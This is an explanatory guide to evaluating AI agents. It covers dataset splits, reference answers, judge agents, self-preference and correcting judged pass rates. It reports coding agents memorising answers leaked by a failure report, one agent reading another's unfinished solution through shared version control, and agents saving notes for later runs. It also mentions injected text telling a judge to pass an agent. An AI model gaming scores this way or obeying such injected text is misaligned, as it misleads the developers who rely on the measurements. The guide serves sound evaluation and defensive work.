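The agreement figures count "insufficient evidence" as a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of judges that lack evidence. Dividing agreement by the share of cases with a verdict suggests that when the judge that searched the log gave a verdict, it was right about three-quarters of the time, much like the live evaluator. The live evaluator did better mainly because it more often had enough evidence to give a verdict, but it still recognised only 60% of the failures that people had labelled.

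Live situations vary between runs, so two versions of an agent may not face the same test. Live situations are better for discovering failures, which the developer can then turn into fixed queries for comparing versions.

An evaluator that plays a customer may also behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start and objected less to errors, which made the agent look more successful.

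Simulated customers can overstate or understate how well an agent does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on retail tasks. On tasks the agent completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with 39% of American participants. It also succeeded with 31% of them on tasks where it always failed in simulation. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks from 67% to 76%.

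### Splitting the queries

If an optimiser can read the queries that decide whether to keep its changes, it can raise the score by memorising answers. The developer therefore needs a *development set* alongside the selection and held-out sets. The optimiser may read everything in the development set, including its own failures and the reference answers. It sees only the scores from the selection set, but reusing that set many times still inflates the winner's result. *AI agents that matter* reports that many agent benchmarks have inadequate held-out sets or none, and that agents have overfitted to these benchmarks by taking shortcuts.

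Related queries must stay in the same set. If two questions come from the same refund policy but are in different sets, an optimiser that reads the first may copy the policy into the agent's instructions, which would let the agent answer the second. A correct answer to the second would then show that the agent knows this policy, but not that it can find policies it hasn't seen. Rewordings and translations of a question must also stay together, as must requests from the same user.

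Suppose a developer has 120 queries from 30 documents, with four queries per document. If the developer assigned queries to the sets at random, about 29 of the 30 documents would have queries in more than one set. It's better to assign whole documents, as follows:

1. Treat documents that overlap, or that a single query needs together, as one group.
2. Sort the groups by type, here 20 documents on common subjects and 10 on rare but costly ones.
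3. Shuffle the groups within each type and deal them out in fixed proportions.
4. Record the result before testing any version of the agent.

| | Common documents | Rare documents | Queries | Available to the optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development set | 6 | 3 | 36 | Everything |
| Selection set | 6 | 3 | 36 | Scores only |
| Held-out set | 8 | 4 | 48 | Nothing |

The held-out set is the largest here because the final result depends on it. Requests that no document can answer need to be added separately, grouped by the reason the agent should refuse them or hand them over.

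Grouping makes the test set less informative, because queries from the same document often succeed or fail together. With *m* queries per document and a correlation of *r* between their results, *n* queries give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 48 held-out queries are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. The rare documents are a bigger problem, since only four of them are in the held-out set.

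A developer with only 20 to 50 queries can't divide them three ways and learn much from each part. It makes more sense to use them all for development, read the answers by hand, and collect new queries for selection and final testing.

### A feedback report that gave away the answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a split. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were asked to write a program that identifies Quran verses in noisy transcripts of people reciting them. Each agent had three runs, each limited to an hour or 30 experiments. In each experiment, the agent changed the program, measured its score and kept the change if it helped. The score was the sum of three types of error, so lower was better, and a blank program scored 2.

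In the first study, the agents optimised on all 258 recordings, and the failure report printed the correct verse numbers whenever the program got them wrong. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. The instructions did not prohibit this kind of memorisation.

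For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings as a held-out set, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the failure report and isolated the runs from one another. Neither agent's programs then contained any memorised verse numbers.

| Average error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First study, optimised recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
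| Second study, optimised recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Same, without errors in rejecting non-recitations | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's large lead on the optimised recordings did not carry over to the held-out score. Most of its held-out error came from a single mistake, when one Codex program failed to reject one of the set's only two recordings that weren't recitations. This added 0.5 to the score. Without this type of error, Codex did better than Claude, so its underlying method was sound. The researchers made four changes at once and can't say how much of the improvement came from fixing the report.

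The agents also found leaks outside the report. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and two Claude runs saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the affected runs from the second study and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project, with no held-out data on the disk.

The split still had two weaknesses. It separated recordings rather than people, and the recordings used for optimisation came from just nine people, some of whom may also appear in the held-out set. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose which program to deploy, so, as they acknowledge, that program's score of 0.079 is not an independent final result.

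An evaluation agent's written feedback can leak answers in the same way. In AI Refinery's example, feedback on a wrong answer to the presidential question might well mention Thomas Jefferson. This does little harm in the development set, because its scores don't decide what to keep. For the selection set, the optimiser should receive only the scores.

### Writing and maintaining reference answers

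Someone who knows the subject should write each reference answer, and a second person should check it. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. It also recommends keeping a solution that passes every check, to prove the task is possible. For their company assistants, van Elburg and colleagues used reference answers that the assistants wrote and experts corrected. This saves time but may favour agents that write in a similar style.

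Errors are common even in well-known test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets are wrong, and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, contain errors. The model's developers audited their own Arabic tests by reviewing every question that at least one strong model got wrong. This is efficient because a faulty reference answer will often make a correct response look wrong. Similarly, Anthropic advises that a task is probably broken if a strong model fails it in all of many attempts.

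An audit should include a random sample of passed runs, because reviewing only failures misses runs that were wrongly passed. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a faulty check passed 94.3% of 4,320 runs, and the corrected figure was 65.5%. All 1,244 wrong verdicts were passes, so an audit of the failed runs would have found none of them. The correction also changed which models ranked highest.

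Reviewers should record why each run failed, because the repair depends on the cause. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes real agent failures from wrong verdicts, broken tasks and runs with too little evidence to decide. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a revised test of data engineering, relaxed scripts that rejected correct results and removed 30 columns whose reference values no reasonable reading of the task could produce. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, two people reviewed every case independently and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five overall verdicts but corrected 165 of the more detailed labels.

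Optimisers can help with audits too. In the Quran study, both coding agents flagged the same recording as mislabelled and declined to fit their programs to it. A human reviewer confirmed the error. Developers can't rely on this, because a wrong label can also mislead an optimiser.

Some questions have several right answers. In van Elburg and colleagues' data, the reference answer to "How many state parks are there in Virginia?" gives six for 1936 and 38 for 2016. A reference answer should list the facts a response must contain, any acceptable alternatives and the date to which it applies. If the question is vague, a request for clarification may also be correct. Tasks that involve actions may have several acceptable final states. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The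 developer has to decide whether to accept such a solution, then update the reference answer or make the rule explicit, and rescore both the incumbent and the candidate.

The test set also needs updating over time. A question about the latest version of a product needs a new answer after each release, and the developer can remove questions that users no longer ask. When the agent reliably passes a query, Anthropic suggests moving it to a *regression suite*, a set of tests that should always pass, so that a failure signals that a later change broke something. If someone has used a held-out query to improve the agent, the developer should move it to the development set and replace it with a new one, ideally from recent traffic. After any replacement, the developer should also run the incumbent on the new set, because its old score came from a different test.

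## Choosing what does the scoring

A developer can score an agent with code that checks the result, with a language model that reads what the agent produced, or with a *judge agent*, a language model that uses tools to gather evidence before scoring. A task often needs more than one of these, because each can check things the others can't.

### One task, three scorers

Suppose a user asks an agent to "book the cheapest refundable flight" from London to Rome on a certain date. The agent searches one airline, books a £120 ticket and tells the user that this was the cheapest refundable fare. But that airline gives refunds only as vouchers, and another airline was selling a cash-refundable ticket for £110.

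Code can look up the booking in the database and check the route, date and price. If the test environment contains every fare, code can check whether a cheaper refundable ticket existed. Its results are exact, but they depend on the fields the developer chose. If the database marks the voucher ticket as "refundable", the code will treat it as refundable. Code also can't check whether the reply explains the refund terms clearly.

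A model that reads only the reply can judge its clarity, but can't check whether the agent made the booking it claims. With the full trajectory, the model can also read the booking confirmation and the fares the agent found. The trajectory still won't include the £110 ticket, because the agent never searched that airline.

A judge agent can open the booking, read the airline's fare rules and run its own search, so it could find both mistakes. It takes longer, though, and on a live website the fares may have changed since the agent being scored made the booking. The judge also needs read-only access, or it might buy a ticket itself.

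| What has to be true | Code | Model reading the trajectory | Judge agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A booking exists for the right date | Can check in the database | Can check if a tool result shows it | Can check by opening the booking |
| The refund is in cash | Can check if the database records it | Can check if the agent opened the fare rules | Can check by reading the fare rules |
| No cheaper refundable ticket was on sale | Can check if the environment holds every fare | Can't check beyond the agent's own searches | Can partly check, since fares change |
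| The reply explains the refund terms clearly | Can't check | Can check | Can check |

Code is the best choice when the developer can define the right result in advance and has access to the final state. *PAUSE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, uses code to score 60 shopping tasks much like the flight booking. The code checks the product, the quantity and size, the voucher and the budget separately, so a developer can see which part to fix. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, bought the right product 90% of the time but chose the best quantity and size only 60% of the time. For open-ended requests, such as comparing a user's morning and evening runs, the benchmark uses a model judge with a list of targets.

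Code can also be too forgiving. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used both code and a model judge to score agents carrying out tasks on a simulated phone. The code compared the final records with the expected ones and gave partial credit. The judge passed a run only if it met all five criteria, including accurate information and no side effects. Among runs with a code score of at least 0.8 out of 1, the judge failed 48% of those by Claude 4.5 Opus and 52% of those by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher code score (0.865 against 0.848), but the judge passed fewer of its runs (41.5% against 48.8%).

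Partial credit explains some of this difference. A flight booking with the wrong date has most of its fields right, so the developer needs to decide which fields must match exactly.

### Agent-as-a-Judge

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, named the judge agent and ran the first substantial test of it. They wrote DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. In one task, the agent being judged has to set up a script that hides text in images, save images at the right resolution, and create images that contain the word "FUTURE". Each requirement after the first depends on the one before it.

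Three open-source coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Three experts then judged whether each agent had met each requirement, and debated their differences until they reached a consensus. Before the debate, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the verdicts. According to the consensus, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed only one whole task and met about 29% of the requirements, counting a requirement only if the agent had also met those it depended on.

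The judge agent checks one requirement at a time. It maps the project's files, finds and reads the ones the requirement refers to, retrieves relevant parts of the trajectory if it has one, and decides whether the agent being scored met the requirement. The plain model judge has no tools for selecting what to read. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts' consensus. The last row, calculated from the consensus, shows the agreement for a judge that marks every requirement as unmet.

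| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain judge, no trajectory | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Judge agent, no trajectory | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Plain judge, with trajectory | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Judge agent, with trajectory | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Average single expert | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Failing every requirement | 78% | 55% | 57% |

The judge agent did about as well as a single expert. The plain judge's 84% on MetaGPT is high only because MetaGPT met so few requirements. On OpenHands, the plain judge without the trajectory did barely better than if it had marked every requirement as failed. It found that the agent had met 11% of the requirements, while the experts found 43%. Adding the trajectory helped the plain judge on two agents but made it much worse on MetaGPT.

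Most of the judge agent's advantage came from finding and reading the right files. On OpenHands, the module that makes the decision agreed with the experts 65% of the time on its own. Agreement rose to 76% when the judge was also given a map of the files, 82% when it could read them, and 90% when it could locate the relevant ones. Zhuge and colleagues left out a memory of earlier verdicts, because one wrong verdict led to others, and a planning module, because it was unstable. They chose the modules using the same tasks they used to measure agreement, so the reported agreement may be slightly too high.

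A judge that is usually right about individual requirements can still be wrong about whole tasks. The judge agent found that GPT-Pilot had completed three tasks, while the experts found that it had completed one.

The judge agent cost $30.58 and took about two hours for the whole set. The plain judge cost almost the same, $29.63, because it read so much unselected material, but took only 11 minutes. The experts spent 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues price at $1,297.50 using a wage of $15 an hour, less than real experts would cost.

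### How the method has developed

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the work that followed. Its first version, from January, sorts judge agents by how much they decide for themselves. *Procedural* judges follow a fixed workflow, *reactive* judges choose their next check based on what they have found so far, and *self-evolving* judges also revise their own rubrics or memory as they work. Like live test situations, self-evolving judges are better suited to finding new failures than to comparing versions of an agent.

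The version that You et al. published in November defines judge agents more strictly. A judge agent must run at least one check and use the result to reach its verdict. A fixed sequence of searches or tests can qualify, but several models that only vote don't, nor does one model under several persona names. In a sample of 34 judges with tools, the most common tools were code execution and search.

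The November survey also compares five such judges with three models that were trained to reason about answers but had no tools. Each had to choose the better of two responses, and the survey reports "no uniform agentic advantage". On the RM-Bench benchmark, a judge that can run code scored 83.7%, against 73.9% for the best model without tools, but the other four judge agents scored between 50% and 67%. On JudgeBench, the best model without tools scored slightly higher than every judge agent.

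This is a weak test of gathering evidence, because the judge receives both responses in full and may have little left to find. The judges also ran on different underlying models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the tools. Still, developers shouldn't assume that adding tools improves a judge. The best evidence for judge agents comes from tasks like DevAI's, where the proof is in files that a plain judge struggles to find.

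Tools also give a judge agent new ways to fail. It can check the wrong claim, rely on a weak source or misread a result, and its verdict may still look well supported. A web page or file may also contain text instructing the judge to pass the agent. You et al. recommend limits on the judge's permissions, explicit rules for when it stops, and a way to refer unresolved cases to a person.

### Judging long trajectories

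*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of judges with people. Its agents operate a Linux desktop by clicking and typing, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The benchmark has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, and 67,264 human labels for the steps in the agents' trajectories. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. A reviewer labelled the same task independently, and the two then compared their labels. The 25 annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours on the work and agreed closely, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.99.

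The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting, with the human reviewers. The scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

| Question about each step | Human reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
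| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was almost as good as people at recognising completed work but much worse at recognising impossible work. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible and the judge only 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, the judge marked 9.7%, so reasoning made it more likely to treat a subgoal as possible. In the flight example, a judge with this weakness might fail an agent that correctly reports that no refundable ticket is on sale.

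For whole trajectories, the judge's verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human label 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. But a task has about nine subgoals, so if mistakes were independent, the judge would get every subgoal right in only 57% of tasks, and a reviewer in 66%. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figures may be higher.

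The judge's own ability matters, but a cheaper model that reasons for longer can beat a stronger one that doesn't:

| Judge | Correct on subgoal completion | Cost for 305 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 94.1% | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | 93.9% | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 91.2% | $15.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 83.8% | $188.99 |

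Luna is the smallest of the three models. It costs about five cents per trajectory and is good enough for frequent tests of completion, but it is weaker than Sol at recognising progress (52.8 against 74.7).

Judges with similar overall agreement can make very different mistakes. Ma and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agents, without seeing the judges' verdicts. By majority vote, the experts passed 44 and failed 56.

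| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failed runs that it passed | Successful runs that it failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 18% | 7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 4% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 4% | 41% |

Qwen and Claude differ by one trajectory in overall agreement, but Qwen marked ten failed runs as successful and Claude only two. Ma and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred to understate success. A strict judge suits release decisions but, as with RubricForge's judge, can hide real improvements.

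In PAUSE, four judges agreed with people on 80% to 87% of trajectories for easy tasks and 77% to 85% for hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro agreed most often and GPT-5 mini least often. Chen and colleagues don't report how many trajectories or annotators they used, so the gap of about one point between the two Gemini models may be due to chance. These figures and those from the phone tasks are lower than the 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are for whole tasks rather than subgoals, and most of the judges are older models.

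### What the judge receives

The judge needs to see the results of the agent's actions as well as the agent's account of them. In one PAUSE task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to compare a user's daily calorie intake with a goal, but it took the intake figure from a daily summary of calories *burned*. The numbers in its reply were plausible, and the error was visible only in the tool call. Ma and colleagues instruct their judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's statements, which is a sensible default for judging any agent that takes actions.

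The full record is sometimes too large for a judge to accept. Wang and colleagues put each trajectory into a single request, which could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's models accepted these requests, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about size or length. A developer who has to shorten the record should note what was left out, since cuts misled both judges in Ren and Ahn's study. A judge agent that opens parts of the record as needed avoids some of this problem if it opens the right ones.

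Comparing a judge with human experts can miss gaps in the evidence they share. Ma and colleagues gave their experts exactly the information the judge received. This is a fair test of how well the judge reads that information, but if the record omits the £110 ticket, the experts and the judge will agree on the wrong verdict. It's therefore worth having a person check some runs in the live system.

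A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini tended to judge a trajectory without comparing it with the reference summary. Developers can test for this by giving the judge a deliberately wrong reference and seeing whether the verdict changes.

When scoring actions, it is often better to write the reference as a rule than as a fixed answer. For example, "the lowest fare with a cash refund at the time of booking" will remain correct after "the £110 ticket" is out of date. The test environment then needs to save the fares that were on sale when the agent booked. A reference trajectory is riskier, because an agent can reach the right result by another route. Gemini 3 Pro completed slightly more of the hard tasks in PAUSE than GPT-5 did (48% against 47%), though its tool calls matched the reference trajectories less closely.

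### Scores or comparisons

An *absolute* judge scores each answer separately, while a *pairwise* judge chooses the better of two answers to the same query. Pairwise judging can separate two answers that would get the same absolute score, which makes it useful for qualities such as clarity. But the winner may still be bad, so a pairwise result doesn't show whether an agent is good enough to release.

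The number of pairwise judgements also grows quickly with the number of versions. Comparing every pair among ten versions takes 45 judgements per query, while scoring each version separately takes ten. If one of the ten is the incumbent, comparing the other nine only with it takes nine judgements, but doesn't directly show which candidate is best.

The two methods work well together under the rule suggested earlier for the search agent. Absolute checks can reject versions that make more mistakes, and pairwise judging can then compare the rest on style.

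### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family. Ma and colleagues looked for it by scoring the same runs with judges from three families. Success rates were higher under the Qwen judge than under the Gemini judge by an average of 6.8 percentage points for five Qwen agents, but only 1.3 points for five other agents.

This was enough to change a result. With the Gemini judge, GPT-5.4 scored almost seven points higher than Qwen 3.5-27B (46.4% against 39.5%), but with the Qwen judge they were level (47.2% and 47.3%). General leniency towards weak agents doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the Qwen and Gemini judges gave the same score to GLM 4.6V, one of the weakest agents from another family. The Claude judge showed almost no preference for the two Claude agents. All three judges ranked the ten agents similarly, with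 correlations of at least 0.95, so the bias mattered mainly for close comparisons.

Wang and colleagues were reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, ranked four Claude models above itself. This is weak evidence that the judge didn't favor itself, because it could have inflated its own score and still come fifth. Rescoring the runs with a judge from another model family would be a better test.

As with generated queries, a model can favour its own family through the choice of tasks. Ma and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Opus to check that their tasks were solvable, and they acknowledge that this might inflate Claude agents' scores.

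Self-preference matters most when a developer is deciding whether to change the agent's underlying model. The judge should then come from a model family that neither version of the agent uses. If the versions differ only in their instructions, the bias is likely to affect them about equally.

### One judge or several

A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 85% of the time. The majority will be right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 85% of the time if they all make the same errors, which is no better than one judge at three times the cost.

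Majority voting worked well for the three experts who assessed GPT-Pilot. Individually, they differed from their final consensus on 9% to 24% of the requirements, but their majority vote differed on only 6%. Because they wrote the consensus themselves, the vote looks better than it would against an independent standard.

Model panels may gain less, and the panel in *PQR* often disagreed with experts. Combining a strict judge such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a lenient one such as Qwen might balance their errors, but Ma and colleagues didn't test a combined vote. Mixing judges from different model families dilutes self-preference. For example, averaging the Qwen judge's scores with those of two unbiased judges would reduce its own family's advantage from 5.5 points to 1.8.

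Judges should give their verdicts before seeing one another's. Discussion can expose a mistake, but You et al. warn that it can also lead the group to a wrong consensus. For many developers, the best use of a second judge is to find cases where it disagrees with the first, so that a person can review them.

### Matching the scorer to the metric

A developer should start with the cheapest scorer that has access to the necessary evidence, and use a more expensive one only for the metrics that need it.

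| Type of metric | Scorer | Main error | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact result, such as a price, date or database record | Code | Checks the wrong field or rejects a valid alternative | Very low per run, plus the time to write it |
| Clarity, tone or structure | Model reading the answer, often pairwise | Applies its own taste or favours its own family | Low |
| Accuracy on a question with a known answer | Model with a reference answer | Ignores the reference or misses an omission | Low |
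| Conduct over a long task | Model with the full trajectory and a high reasoning setting | Misjudges whether a step was possible or useful | Medium: about 5 to 82 cents per desktop task |
| Claims that depend on files, databases or websites | Judge agent with read-only tools | Looks in the wrong place or at data that has changed | Medium to high: similar in price to a plain judge on DevAI, but about ten times slower |
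| Close comparison of agents built on different models | Judges from several other families | Shares mistakes across the panel | One judge's cost multiplied by the size of the panel |
| Serious failures and disputed verdicts | People with access to the live system | Overlooks details or interprets the requirement differently | Highest: about 40 times the judge agent's cost on DevAI |

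## Checking the evaluator against people

A developer checks whether a judge's scores can be trusted by having people label a sample of the agent's answers and comparing their labels with the judge's scores. Expert time is expensive, so the developer has to decide which answers to have labeled, how many, and when to repeat the check.

### Labelling a sample

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the version of the agent that the judge will score.
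2. Ask at least two people who know the subject to label every answer separately. They should use the judge's rubric and see the same evidence, but not the judge's verdict or the name of the version that wrote the answer.
3. Measure how often the people agree with each other, and rewrite the rubric if they often disagree.
4. Settle the remaining disagreements by discussion or majority vote, so that each answer has one label.
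5. Compare the judge with these labels, separately for each metric.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) checked two model judges in much this way. Ten agents chose experiments to work out the mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction, and the judges scored the agents' reasoning on four metrics. Two independent researchers with chemistry expertise labelled 60 samples of reasoning, six from each agent, without seeing the judges' scores or the agents' names. They labelled the samples on only two of the metrics, chosen because the judges' scores on them differed substantially between agents and correlated with the agents' accuracy on the task. The labels supported the judges' scores for predicting experimental results, but supported the scores for designing experiments less consistently.

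Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, also measured how consistent their experts were. Five experts labelled 35 answers from ChatInvent, a drug discovery assistant at AstraZeneca, on completeness, relevancy, structural clarity and scope adherence (whether the agent kept to its intended job). Five of the answers were repeats, and the experts gave these the same label as before only 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge couldn't match every label.

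The experts agreed with each other fairly well on completeness (a kappa of 0.63) but poorly on the other three metrics (0.12 to 0.27). On scope adherence, one expert marked 1 of 30 answers as below target, while another marked 13. Such a large gap suggests the experts read the rubric differently, and no judge could agree with all of them.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts' majority vote more than the experts agreed with one another. Granqvist and colleagues warn that this comparison favours the judge, because a majority vote contains less noise than one person's labels. A fairer test would compare each expert, and the judge, with the majority of the other experts.

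The answers on which the judge and the people disagree are also worth reading. On completeness, Gemini was stricter than the experts in all seven disagreements. In four of them, it had deducted marks because a table lacked a column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the same omission but still called the answer complete. The rubric could have settled whether a missing column makes an answer incomplete. On structural clarity, Gemini was more lenient in all four disagreements, and it gave a good mark to an answer that consisted only of an error message.

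### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose people rate 90 of 100 answers as good and the judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with people 90% of the time but misses all 10 bad answers. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 because a judge that passes everything would reach 90% by chance.

When failures are rare, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. In the drug discovery study, the experts' majority vote contained no negative labels for relevancy or structural clarity. The judges matched most of these labels but had low kappas. Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge would notice an irrelevant answer, because the sample didn't contain one.

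Two separate rates are more informative. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The strict Claude judge that Ma and colleagues chose for their phone tasks had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%.

A judge's specificity is hard to measure when the agent is good. If 90% of the agent's answers are good, a random sample of 50 will contain about five bad ones. A judge that fails four of the five has a measured specificity of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. To narrow the interval, the developer can label more random answers or look for more bad ones, for instance in past complaints.

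Looking for bad answers can distort the result, though, if they are unusually hard or easy to judge. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, 96% of its flags were correct in a balanced sample, but only 67% in a sample Crayton had filled with difficult responses. A difficult sample is good for finding a judge's weaknesses, but a random one is better for estimating its error rates.

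### Correcting the pass rate

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how many answers are actually good. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this estimate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

The answers that the judge passes are a mixture of good answers it recognised and bad answers it missed:

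judged pass rate = sensitivity × true pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true pass rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true pass rate gives:

judged pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction:

**true pass rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of answers, the true pass rate is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.6, or 66.7%.

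The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. When it is 0, the judged pass rate contains no information about the true pass rate, and the formula divides by zero.

The corrected figure needs a confidence interval, because it depends on two samples. The test answers are only a sample of what the agent might produce, and the sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties as follows, where *p* is the judged pass rate and *t* the corrected one:

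variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *n* is the number of test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. The first term shrinks as the developer runs more test queries, but the other two shrink only as people label more answers. All three are divided by *J*², so a weak judge makes them larger.

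With 600 test answers and 200 human labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, the 66.7% in the example has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Unlimited test queries would only reduce the margin to about 8 points. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected pass rate there is 0%, which cuts off the lower half of the interval.

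If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers, the margin would be about 6.5 points, so the judge makes the estimate less precise in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that the corrected estimate was more precise than the one from human labels alone. A developer who needs a single pass rate should consider using only the human labels. A judge is more useful for scoring many versions or finding the queries an agent fails on.

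### Checking again after a change

Suppose an optimiser rewrites the agent's instructions, and the judged pass rate rises from 70% to 76%. The new answers sound more authoritative, so the judge now passes 50% of the bad ones, up from 30%. Its specificity has therefore dropped from 0.7 to 0.5, while its sensitivity is still 0.9. The true pass rate is now (0.76 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.4, or 65%.

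| Out of 600 answers | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good answers | 400 | 390 |
| Good answers that the judge passed | 360 | 351 |
| Bad answers | 200 | 210 |
| Bad answers that the judge passed | 60 | 105 |
| **Judged pass rate** | **70%** | **76%** |
| **True pass rate** | **66.7%** | **65%** |

The score rose by six points while the agent got slightly worse. Applying the correction with the old specificity would increase the error, because it would put the new version's true pass rate at 76.7%, an apparent gain of ten points. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the share of good answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, so the developer has to check the judge again on the new version's answers.

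The labels probably couldn't prove that the agent got worse. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled for each version, the margin of error on the new pass rate is about 15 points, far more than the 1.7-point difference. But the labels would show that the judge now catches 50 of 100 bad answers instead of 70. That drop is unlikely to be chance, and it is enough reason not to trust the six-point gain.

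A shift in the judge's errors can also hide a real improvement. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version is two percentage points better, but the judge is three points less sensitive on the new version's answers, so the judged pass rate falls by a quarter of a point.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger distortions in real data. Two LLM judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but both judges scored it well below Qwen.

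| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology (percentage points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

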